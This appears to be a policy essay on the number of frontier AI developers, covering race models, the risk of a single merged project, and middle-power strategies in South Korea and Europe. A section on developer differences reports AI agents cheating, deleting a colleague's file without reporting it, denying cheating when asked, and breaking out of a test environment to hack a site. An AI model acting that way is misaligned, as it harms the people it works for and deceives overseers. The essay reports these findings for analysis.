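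A leader would also make agreements easier to reach. Two developers form one pair that has to trust each other, whereas ten form 45 pairs. Bostrom's main argument for a benign singleton is that it could solve coordination problems, above all arms races, that might be unsolvable among many independent powers. Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could hold in a close AI race. Under the arms control of the 1980s, he argues, Washington and Moscow each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in AI brings decisive power, a country could gain that power by cheating. He proposes instead that the democracies win the race first and then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for limits on dangerous technology.

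The last part of the case is security. A developer can lose its lead overnight if thieves copy its model's weights or the methods behind it, and fewer projects mean fewer places to defend. Aschenbrenner thinks no start-up can withstand all-out espionage by a state. More developers could also mean more hurried racing and more chances for misuse.

These are strong arguments for being ahead of an authoritarian rival, but weaker ones for having a single developer, because a country can be well ahead with several competing companies. Amodei's own plan would put one bloc in the lead, with many actors inside it. He proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips with each other, deny them to adversaries, reject AI-powered repression and gradually admit more members.

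*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei, rejects the way he frames the fear of authoritarian states. It argues that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people, and that outsiders should ask whether it is aggressive toward other countries. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China. The reply is a good warning against treating "authoritarian" and "aggressive" as synonyms. But the distinction is less useful for predicting what any government, including the US government, would do with an advantage nobody has had before, since past restraint may only have reflected what it could get away with.

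The plan also has a problem in the period before victory. Aschenbrenner would offer the deal once it became clear that the United States was going to win, but he predicts that the temptation to strike first will be tremendous while the outcome is open. A government that expects to become permanently subordinate has a strong reason to sabotage its rival's data centres before then. *Against Aschenbrenner* also argues that describing AI development as a national race for survival helps to create the dangerous world being described. This is hard to test, because we can't observe how events would have unfolded without the rhetoric. At a minimum, a government that has told its citizens for years that it must beat China will find it awkward to announce a six-month pause.

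### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most careful attempt to weigh these considerations together. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The note examines how racing, the concentration of power and the security of model weights would change if Western governments merged their countries' leading projects into one.

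A merger would end the race between Western companies, but Forethought expects this to help less than it seems. Regulation could also slow that race, teams inside one project might still compete, and some competition is healthy, as when rivals inspect each other's models or publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western compute should increase the American lead and make a later pause easier. But China might respond by merging its own projects, stealing more or blockading Taiwan, and bureaucracy and lost innovation could slow the American side.

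Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. One project would have more resources than any of several competing projects, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose a secret loyalty or other malpractice. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. It would also grow closer to the American government, because the president's attention would not be divided among several projects. Good design could reduce these risks. Many companies might adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law might forbid the project to lobby or to invest in the media. Forethought considers these arrangements less reliable than real competitors, because a government can drop a policy more easily than a company can ignore its rivals.

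A single project would have fewer systems to attack and could draw on the government's best defences. But it would also be a more valuable target, attract attacks sooner, and have more staff and buildings to protect if it grew very large. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging projects would do more to protect model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which would have the skill and an even stronger motive to steal them.

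Forethought thinks nobody should be confident either way. Its best guess is that a merger would be "probably net bad", because of the risks from concentrated power. It lists several ways this could be wrong: only a single project might be securable, regulation might fail to restrain competing companies, China might not speed up much, or someone might design a merged project with safeguards that last. The conclusion also depends heavily on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, below 10 percent, which it says is lower than many others do. It has not modelled the trade-off. Someone who thinks the danger is 50 percent, and that a merger would reduce it substantially, could accept the rest of the analysis and still favour merging.

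Forethought disputes the claim that the debate is pointless because AI will end up in one project anyway. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to build, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs, so rising costs may reduce the number of developers without reducing it to one. Governments could also limit the leader's advantage by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the "effective" compute used for its best model. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more processing, and has recently grown roughly tenfold a year, with training budgets growing about 3.5-fold and methods improving about 2.8-fold. The rule would therefore keep rivals about a year behind, if the government could enforce it against the most powerful company in the world.

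Forethought also thinks that how well either arrangement is designed matters more than which one is chosen. A merged project might do only the initial training and safety tests, and have to give several private companies access to models close to the state of the art. Separate projects might need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The comparison covers only the West, though, and in practice the separate projects could all be American, so it supports having more than one developer but doesn't show that any should be in Japan or Brazil.

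### Two rival states, each with one developer

If two hostile states each had one frontier developer under full government control, there would be two independent actors instead of a single leader. This would give other countries some protection as long as neither pulled decisively ahead. It leaves open whether having two actors would also check either government's power over its own citizens.

Having AI developers in other countries mostly does not protect people from a leader who controls the AI in their own. A foreign developer has the expertise to recognise a secret loyalty in a model, but it has no access to the model and little credibility with the public of an enemy state. Citizens cannot switch to its products if their government blocks them, and it cannot make the government's robot soldiers hesitate to follow orders. The slower pressures that Bostrom describes, such as emigration,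 foreign ideas and the fear of being overtaken, would partly survive, which is an advantage over a world with one ruler. However, they work over decades, and better surveillance would weaken several of them.

Rivalry between countries may even worsen the concentration of AI development within one of them. In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, an American company develops AI that can do AI research in 2029, and competitors in China and elsewhere follow within months. In response, the American government moves all the country's AI development into one classified project.

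Rulers who fear a coup often split their armed forces so that no one commander can take over, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that dividing power over AI in a similar way is useful only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. Checking this is what computer scientists call a hitting-set problem. One lists the actors each route depends on, then looks for the smallest group that includes at least one actor from every route.

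Suppose a president starts to misuse the government's AI. The country might recover through a court order that a cloud company carries out, an army unit that still takes orders from people, or an independent developer that exposes the plot using servers rented from the same cloud company. A president who won over the cloud company and the army unit would block all three routes. Adding five more developers on the same cloud wouldn't make this any harder, but adding one with its own data centre would, because the president would have to win over that developer too.

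In each of the two rival states, every domestic route runs through the government, so the government alone can block them all. Adding developers therefore does not always supply the missing checks. Developers abroad can limit what a state does to other countries, but limiting what it does at home takes developers, courts or armed forces that the government cannot command. A middle power that creates a national developer to be independent of Washington or Beijing still has to decide who inside the country could stop its own government from misusing that developer.

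## Judging the dangers of many developers

Each additional developer could act as a check on the others, but it could also cut corners, lose control of a model or publish something it should have kept private. People who want fewer developers tend to treat two worries as one. The first is racing, in which competition pushes even careful developers to take risks they would rather avoid. The second is that some disasters need only one careless developer, however well the rest behave, so the risk can grow with the number of developers. A new laboratory in Seoul or São Paulo might increase this second risk without speeding up the race at all, so it helps to consider them separately.

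### A race in which the fastest team wins

The usual starting point is a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference because only the winner's AI is switched on.

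A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is roughly what overtaking is worth to it. If it holds back and lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It will therefore overtake if

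s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or, after rearranging, s > Δ/e.

So the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e, capped at 1, without tempting the second team to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, which means a 75 percent chance of disaster. The second team would have to drop its safety to 0.05 to catch up, and that would be worth 0.05 to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − 0.8) × 0.25, which is also 0.05, so the second team gains nothing by catching up. Halving the enmity to 0.4 would double the leader's safety to 0.5.

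The formula describes the best outcome the leader can hope for. If the second team abandons all precautions, the leader has to lower its own level of precaution to 0.2 to stay ahead, and then neither team gains by changing its level.

### How extra teams shrink the lead

To see what happens with more teams, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. If µ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the weakest possible capability to the strongest. The larger µ is, the more capability matters relative to dropping precautions.

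With n teams, the average lead of the first over the second is µ/(n + 1). The reason is simple: n random points cut the line from 0 to µ into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, and the lead is one of those gaps. Two teams have an average lead of 0.33 when µ is 1, and five teams have one of 0.17. Averaging the leader's risk over all possible leads gives, for µ = 1,

risk = 1 − [1 − (1 − e)ⁿ⁺¹] / [e(n + 1)].

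This is a tidier form of the paper's own result. At an enmity of 0.8, the chance of disaster is 59 percent with two teams, 69 percent with three, 79 percent with five and 89 percent with ten. Nobody knows how to measure µ for real AI developers, so these figures are not forecasts. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is only 10 percent with two teams and 22 percent with five. In both cases, the risk rises with the number of teams.

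Every team would prefer a race in which all of them took more care. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to a promise by the winner to share its gains, and includes a formula for each team's average payoff. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.8, each team can expect 0.25 from the race, but would get 0.6 if both took full precautions. With five teams, the figures are 0.075 and 0.36. No team can gain the difference by being careful on its own, because it would lose the race.

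Armstrong and colleagues found one exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', a strong team expects to win without taking big risks, and only weak teams take them. The more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. This effect dominates where skill matters much more than recklessness. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. AI developers are closer to the case of known capabilities because they publish test scores for most of their models, though they can't be sure what their rivals' unreleased models can do. Armstrong and colleagues advise teams that know each other's capabilities to merge.

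### Luck, and the frustrated runner-up

In the original model the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

The parameter m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a score advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, and 88 percent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, and the leader's safety is again its lead divided by its enmity. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same cut in safety improves a state's odds of winning by more. Frontier AI in 2026 is probably fairly decisive, since developers know roughly what they will gain from another increase in compute.

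Luck also affects whether secrecy makes a race safer. In a highly decisive race between bitter rivals, it is safer if neither knows how close the other is. In a less decisive race, openness is safer, because a state that can see it is far behind stops trying. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of not knowing a rival's progress with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

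Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This matters for a world of many developers, since all of them run risky experiments before they have a finished product. When the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so both become less careful. In the version where neither state knows how capable it is, if winner and loser contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 0.9, each chooses only 55 percent of the safety it would otherwise have chosen.

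*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) departs further from the simple formula. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time and repeatedly decide whether to use it now or wait until they understand the risks better. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, which is often the safest situation. Two states that are level can both wait, because each has a fair chance of winning safely. The danger comes from a hostile state that is behind but still capable, because its only chance is to deploy something it doesn't yet understand. If that state catches up, the shared risk falls, whereas the simple formula implies that a smaller lead is always worse.

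Stafford and colleagues get similar results with three racers. When enmity and the laggards' prospects are moderate, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader. They still suspect that more racers usually add risk, because waiting is less attractive to a country with five rivals than to a country with one. For a government trying to slow a rival, these results imply that keeping it a few months behind may be worse than either leaving it alone or forcing it out of the race.

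Racing is not inevitable in the models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models two players who must choose between always being careful and always cutting corners. If the chance of losing everything by cutting corners is below about 52 percent, both players cut corners. If it is above 92 percent, both are careful. In between, either behavior can persist once both players have adopted it.

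*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds the same kind of split between two firms that can change speed at any moment. At intermediate levels of danger, racing at full speed and pausing together can both be stable. Faster progress on safety, greater danger and more patient firms all make a joint pause easier to sustain. But in the paper's main example, even very fast safety progress does not rule out racing. Each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and each additional firm near the front is one more that the rest must trust to hold back.

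### Whether one developer takes everything

All of these models have a finish line. The AI market of 2026 doesn't obviously have one, since several developers earn money at the same time and customers switch between them. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which teams split the income from their products each round in proportion to how fast they work. A team that skips precautions may get caught and earn nothing for that round.

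Suppose skipping precautions doubles a team's speed. If five teams are all careful, each gets a fifth of the market. If only one skips precautions, it would get a third, so doing so stops being worthwhile for that round once the chance of getting caught exceeds 40 percent. With two teams the threshold is 25 percent, and with twenty it is 47.5 percent. A market with more teams therefore needs somewhat better policing, though on these assumptions the threshold never passes 50 percent. A large enough prize at the end would outweigh all of this.

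People in this debate disagree more about how large that prize is than about anything in the algebra. Someone who fears a single leader because AI could bring decisive power is assuming that losing to that leader would be intolerable, which in the race model means enmity is close to 1. That person can't dismiss racing as a minor drawback of having more developers. Someone who expects AI to be an enormous but otherwise normal industry has less reason to fear either a race or a single leader.

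### Whether safety always costs speed

Some precautions slow a developer down, such as delaying a release for a month of tests, but others improve the product. A company that buys an AI agent to write software does not want one that fakes its test results, so a developer that fixes this may gain customers. According to Forethought, such "races to the top" require that buyers want the safer system and can tell which one it is.

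That condition covers some dangers much better than others. A hospital will notice if a model invents diagnoses, but not whether the same model would help a stranger make a nerve agent, and it may not care, because the victims are not its responsibility. Competition should therefore do most for safety that protects the customer and least for safety that protects everybody else. The race model fits this second kind of safety fairly well.

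Better safety technology does not always reduce the danger either. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a modest improvement can lead a state to deploy a powerful system it had considered too dangerous to use, which raises the total risk. This effect is strongest between moderate rivals, because bitter rivals would have deployed the system even without the improvement. Larger improvements lower the total risk again.

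### Whether countries far behind add to the race

For most governments, this is the assumption that matters. In the version of the race with known capabilities, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. A third team would have to give up even more safety to win, so it has even less reason to try. For example, if the leader's capability is 1.0, the second team's is 0.8 and enmity is 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25. Adding one new national developer at 0.3, or even ten, wouldn't change that figure, but adding one at 0.9 would halve it.

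Risk rises steadily with each added team in Armstrong and colleagues' model because they draw every team's capability from the same range, so a newcomer is as likely as any other team to rank near the top. With ten teams already competing, an eleventh has a 2 in 11 chance of being among the best two. A real newcomer with a hundredth of the leader's compute has almost no chance. The leading American developer's closest rival is usually another American company, with Chinese companies some months further behind. None of these companies has a reason to skip a safety test because of India's Sarvam models, which are built for clinics and schools.

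The race can become more dangerous even when the number of teams falls. Suppose the leader is at 1.0 and its two nearest rivals are at 0.6 and 0.5. With an enmity of 0.8, the leader can keep its safety level at 0.5. If the rivals merge into one team at 0.9, the leader's safety level drops to 0.125. The advice to merge is sound when the merging teams include the leader, but much less so when they are the runners-up. Middle powers that pool their efforts would do little harm with a model two years behind the frontier. A joint project that reached the frontier could do more, especially if one of the superpowers saw it as belonging to the other side.

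A country far behind can still intensify the race, because leaders may expect it to catch up by stealing model weights, finding a better method or getting a large delivery of chips. *The IAEA Solution* analyses pacts in which a laggard gives up a risky technology and the leader shares other knowledge in return. Leaders would have no reason to make such pacts if laggards never mattered. A developer that is behind, or not racing at all, can also have an accident.

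### When one mistake is enough

Imagine several laboratories that have each found a way to make AI much better at designing molecules. The method would speed up drug research, and it would also help poisoners. Each laboratory has to decide whether to publish. All of them mean well, publishing would in fact be a mistake, and each has a 5 percent chance of misjudging this. Once one laboratory publishes, it makes no difference that the others held back. If they err independently, the chance that at least one of n laboratories publishes is

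1 − 0.95ⁿ.

That comes to 23 percent with five laboratories and 64 percent with twenty. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The risk grows even if every laboratory is as careful and competent as before, because the most optimistic one in effect makes the decision. To keep the total at 5 percent, each of twenty laboratories would need an error rate of about a quarter of one percent, roughly one-twentieth the rate of a laboratory acting alone.

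The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the laboratories judge independently. If the twenty laboratories worked in ten pairs that always reached the same verdict, the total would be 40 percent, and if all of them relied on the same tests and advisers, it would be close to 5 percent. Real developers are somewhere in between, because they read the same papers and hire each other's staff but answer to different owners and governments. Laboratories can also avoid the curse by agreeing that nobody publishes until most of them think it wise.

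The risks of accidents and theft add up across developers in the same way. Any developer might let a dangerous system escape from a test or lose its weights to a thief, and any user of a downloadable model might misuse it. An extra developer adds to the total only if it holds something dangerous. A developer far behind the frontier therefore counts if last year's capabilities are still dangerous, as those that help with cyberattacks may well be.

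### When everyone has to fail

Other harms become less likely as the number of developers grows. A country loses access to AI only if every supplier cuts it off. A secret loyalty in a widely used model stays secret only if every outsider able to find it either doesn't look or keeps quiet. If each of n developers fails independently with a probability of 5 percent, the chance that they all fail is 0.05ⁿ.

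| Developers | At least one fails | All fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 20 | 64% | practically zero |

In the table, adding a second developer raises the chance that at least one fails by 4.75 percentage points and lowers the chance that all fail by the same amount. A second developer is therefore worth having if total failure would be worse than a single failure. A third raises the chance of at least one failure by another 4.5 points but lowers the chance of total failure by only 0.24, so it is worth adding only if total failure would be more than 19 times as bad as a single failure. For a fourth, total failure would have to be more than 361 times as bad. The first few developers provide most of the protection against total failure, but each additional one still raises the chance that at least one fails.

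The break-even point moves if developers are more likely to fail as backups than to cause an accident. Suppose each has a 30 percent chance of being unavailable when needed, perhaps because a hostile government can pressure it, and still only a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. Adding a third developer then lowers the chance that all of them are unavailable by 6.3 percentage points, which is more than it adds in accident risk. Adding a fourth lowers it by 1.9 points, which is less than it adds in accident risk. This favours a handful of independent developers over one or twenty, though the exact number depends on probabilities that nobody knows.

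Backups also have to fail for different reasons, but developers that share a cloud company would all go down with it. If that company has a 1 percent chance of going down, the chance of losing every developer at once is at least 1 percent, however many there are. Developers after the second therefore add accident risk and almost no protection against a cut-off.

The hardest case to classify is an AI system that escapes human control. If one such system could do irreparable damage before anyone reacted, a single careless developer would be enough to cause a disaster, and every additional developer near the frontier would add to the risk. But other developers' systems might find it, patch the software it was exploiting and shut it out. The disaster would then happen only if all those defences failed, and having several capable developers would help. Much of the disagreement about how many developers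 there should be depends on whether people expect attackers or defenders to have the advantage. Defence also requires models good enough to keep up with the attacker, which a developer three years behind may not have.

### How much developers differ

So far every developer has had the same chance of failing. In practice some are far more careful than others, at least in ways that testers can measure. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat, meaning they exploit a loophole or break a rule instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

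Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating over 25 scenarios. The figures below come from the tracker and from InternetUA's report on its results, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
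| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, though two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse. Many would-be national developers start from someone else's open weights, so their models may inherit the tendency to cheat unless they train it out. The ranking is also evidence against the idea that safety always slows developers down, because the developers with the lowest cheating rates are among the leaders in capability. However, paying customers notice cheating, so developers may have a commercial reason to fix it.

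Britain's AI Security Institute found a much narrower spread in July 2026, when it tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 attempts, or 14.1 percent, and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the models would not admit it when asked. The models were older and the tasks different from Gray Swan's, so the two sets of rates can't be compared directly. But they do show that a developer that scores well on one test may not score well on another. The institute thinks cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains its models, not only on how capable they are, which is mildly encouraging for newcomers willing to copy good practice.

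Deleting a colleague's file is far from a catastrophe, but a model that misbehaves when little is at stake may behave worse when more is, as the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests. There is some evidence for this. InternetUA cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. It also reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI has the best scores in Gray Swan's table, so a good average score does not rule out serious incidents.

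Safeguards against misuse are also uneven. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of four leading models withstood the same attacks that cheaply broke the other two.

When developers differ this much, who they are matters more than how many there are. Suppose four developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and a fifth has a 30 percent chance. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 33 percent, but it would be about 4 percent without the fifth. With twenty developers at 1 percent each, it would be 18 percent, so many careful developers can be safer than a small group with one reckless member. A government that wants to add a developer should therefore worry less about raising the number than about whether the newcomer would be as careful as the best existing developers. Common tests and agreements could help ensure that it is.

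The number of developers may be the wrong measure of the chances of failure, because one company can release many models. Google's three models in Gray Swan's table range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. Merging every developer in the world into one project would end the race between them, but if the project released as many models as they do now and tested them as unevenly, it would have nearly as many chances to make a decisive mistake.

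## Choosing what a country should build, adapt or import

A middle power has little say in how many developers compete at the frontier, but it can decide whether to spend its own money on building models, adapting other people's, or buying access to the best ones. The right choice depends on how AI develops over the next few years, and governments have to commit the money before they know how it will develop.

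### Speed and the frontier premium

In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy (2026) reduces this uncertainty to two variables. These are how fast the frontier advances and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. Each can be high or low, which gives four scenarios.

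In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large. Huge amounts of compute keep producing better models, the leading companies stop others from copying them, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has the means and motive to keep the best systems for itself. Winter-Levy advises countries in this scenario to hold a position in the AI supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

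The names of the other three scenarios suggest where they belong. "Tiered Access" fits slow progress with a large premium. The leader sells its best models to favoured customers, and other countries have time to negotiate access. "Transform or Die" fits fast progress with a small premium. Everyone gets powerful AI at about the same time, so firms that reorganise slowly lose to faster foreign competitors. "Adopt for Advantage" fits slow progress with a small premium. Anyone can buy similar models, and the gains go to whoever uses them best.

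Winter-Levy concedes that the two variables are not fully independent. The premium in capability is the lag in months multiplied by the speed of progress. If open models trail by four months and the frontier gains 1.1 points a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the premium is 4.4 points. If progress tripled in speed and the lag stayed at four months, the premium would be about 13 points. A country that expects fast progress should therefore be cautious about assuming that cheap alternatives will be good enough.

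Winter-Levy's advice to look for chokepoints holds in almost every scenario, and chokepoints are most valuable in the worst ones. Winter-Levy also warns against waiting for certainty. Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone could know what they would be worth.

### Four ways to deal with the superpowers

Chatham House sorts strategies by how a country relates to others and recommends four: specialise, align, share or hedge. A country that specialises makes itself indispensable at one step of the supply chain, as the Netherlands did with ASML. One that aligns commits to a single superpower in return for good terms, as the United Arab Emirates did with the United States. Sharing means pooling resources with other middle powers. A country that hedges, such as Japan, buys from several foreign suppliers and builds its own systems only where independence is essential.

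These approaches suit different parts of Carnegie's matrix. Hedging works best when the premium is small, because several suppliers sell something good enough. It fails if only one country has the model that others need. Specialising and aligning are better suited to a large premium, but a country that aligns risks its patron becoming unable or unwilling to supply it. Countries can also combine these approaches. A Dutch government could use ASML to bargain with Washington and still run its tax office on open-weight models.

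### Training a frontier model

Anton Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment fellow who writes about middle powers, estimates in *The Moonshot* (2026) that building a frontier developer outside the United States and China would cost roughly $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 million AI chips, in data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Softening political opposition, for instance with electricity subsidies | $80 billion |
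| Staff | $65 billion |
| Renting compute until the data centres are ready | $25 billion |
| Buying existing developers | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht calls these figures informed guesses, and at least one looks too high. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but their pay would total only $3–5 billion over four years. The correction hardly matters, because chips and data centres make up more than half of the total.

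The sum is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the five biggest American technology companies plan to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. But those companies have revenue to pay for their spending, and Leicht thinks only a coalition of governments could raise the $125 billion. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he doubted any treasury would agree to buy its share.

Even a fully funded project would depend on the United States at first. It would need Nvidia's chips, which Washington could refuse to license, and coding agents from the companies it meant to compete with. Leicht suggests that the coalition threaten to withhold chip-making machines and materials if Washington blocks the sale. He admits that this would use up most of the leverage middle powers have.

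### Following a few months behind

Most national developers aim lower and try to stay some months behind the leaders. Leicht objects that both kinds of "fast follower" have problems. A developer that does everything independently but more slowly pays nearly the full cost of a frontier developer and never has the best product to sell. Learning from the leaders' models, for example by distillation, is cheaper but requires access to those models. If the United States restricts access to its best systems, the follower has nothing to copy. If access stays open, the country could buy the better model instead of building its own.

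This is a good argument against relying on a follower, but it leaves out the cases between full access and none. A hospital that loses its American model for two weeks would benefit from having a year-old domestic one. Leicht partly agrees. He thinks followers can serve as a fallback and handle sensitive data, as long as governments don't force their own firms to use inferior products to keep the follower in business.

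South Korea has run the most public test of the approach. In 2025 its science ministry chose five groups of companies from 15 applicants to build national models. According to Particle's *South Korea Selects Five Consortia for Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project*, their models had to perform at least 95 percent as well as the best systems released anywhere in the previous six months. The ministry eliminates groups in stages. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that it first cut the groups led by Naver Cloud and NC AI. The start-up Motif Technologies joined later.

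In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif too, although it had the best benchmark results of the four remaining teams. The ministry then released the full scores, which 최, 안 and 서 (2026) report in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*.

| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
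| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif beat LG by 4 points on benchmarks but scored 2.4 points lower with experts and 4.8 lower with users. Letting expert and user scores outweigh a benchmark lead makes sense if South Korea wants models that people will use in offices and schools, but it is an odd way to pursue a target defined by the frontier. Kim (2026) reports that Motif scored 47 on the international index that supplied part of the benchmark mark. That score meets the target of 95 percent of the best model only if no recent model has scored above 49.5. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that the ministry concluded frontier models were moving too fast and raised the need for a top-tier Korean model.

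The budget explains much of the difficulty. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*, quotes officials who put six months' rent for the next stage's chips at about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won (very roughly $85 million) for all three. The ministry promised about 1,000 chips, but it is unclear whether that is per team or for all three. The price suggests 1,000 each, which works out at about 9,000 won, or six to seven dollars, per chip per hour. If the teams shared 1,000 chips, the rate would be an implausible 27,000 won. Even 3,000 chips would be a thousandth of the number in Leicht's plan.

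The finalists are scaling up anyway. Kim reports that LG's latest model has 750 billion weights, while the largest foreign models have passed a trillion and are heading for two or three trillion. The ministry will pick the last two teams early in 2027 (박, 2026, *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*). Han's *Second Round of Dokpamo* (2026) reports that the ministry also sees limits in spreading money over several competitors and is weighing investments on the scale of a trillion won, possibly in a model led by particular companies. A trillion won is about $700 million, or one seven-hundredth of Leicht's total. The chips would still be foreign. The current batch are Nvidia B200s, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026).

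Europe's followers are private companies with government backing. In July 2026 Semafor described Mistral as the only European firm anywhere near the frontier. Mistral owns its weights and can keep using them whatever the US government does, but it trains on Nvidia chips, so it needs American permission to grow. Leicht has suggested that European allies sustain it as a joint fallback.

The alliance between Cohere and Aleph Alpha is smaller than its publicity suggests. BriefGlance's *AI's New Axis* (2026) reports that Cohere had raised $1.6 billion since 2019. That sum and the $600 million that the retailer Schwarz Group promised the alliance would together pay for about six days of Leicht's project. That money may be plenty for a company that sells secure software to banks and ministries, which is a different business from developing frontier models. Germany now depends partly on a Canadian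 company for its models, and both countries still import their chips.

### Specialising in industry

Brookings sees industrial and physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots and machines, as the most realistic opportunity for middle powers. German factories hold a lot of data that no American laboratory can collect from the internet. Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, told DW that smaller, specialised models would let Germany catch up without the trillion-dollar gamble the two superpowers are making.

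Japan's Noetra is a more expensive version of the same idea. Its planned 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips would be about nine times the three Korean teams' combined total. Germany also depends on Nvidia. *Germany and NVIDIA sign industrial AI declaration in Berlin* (Daws, 2026) reports that the German government signed a declaration with Nvidia on AI models for industry in October 2026.

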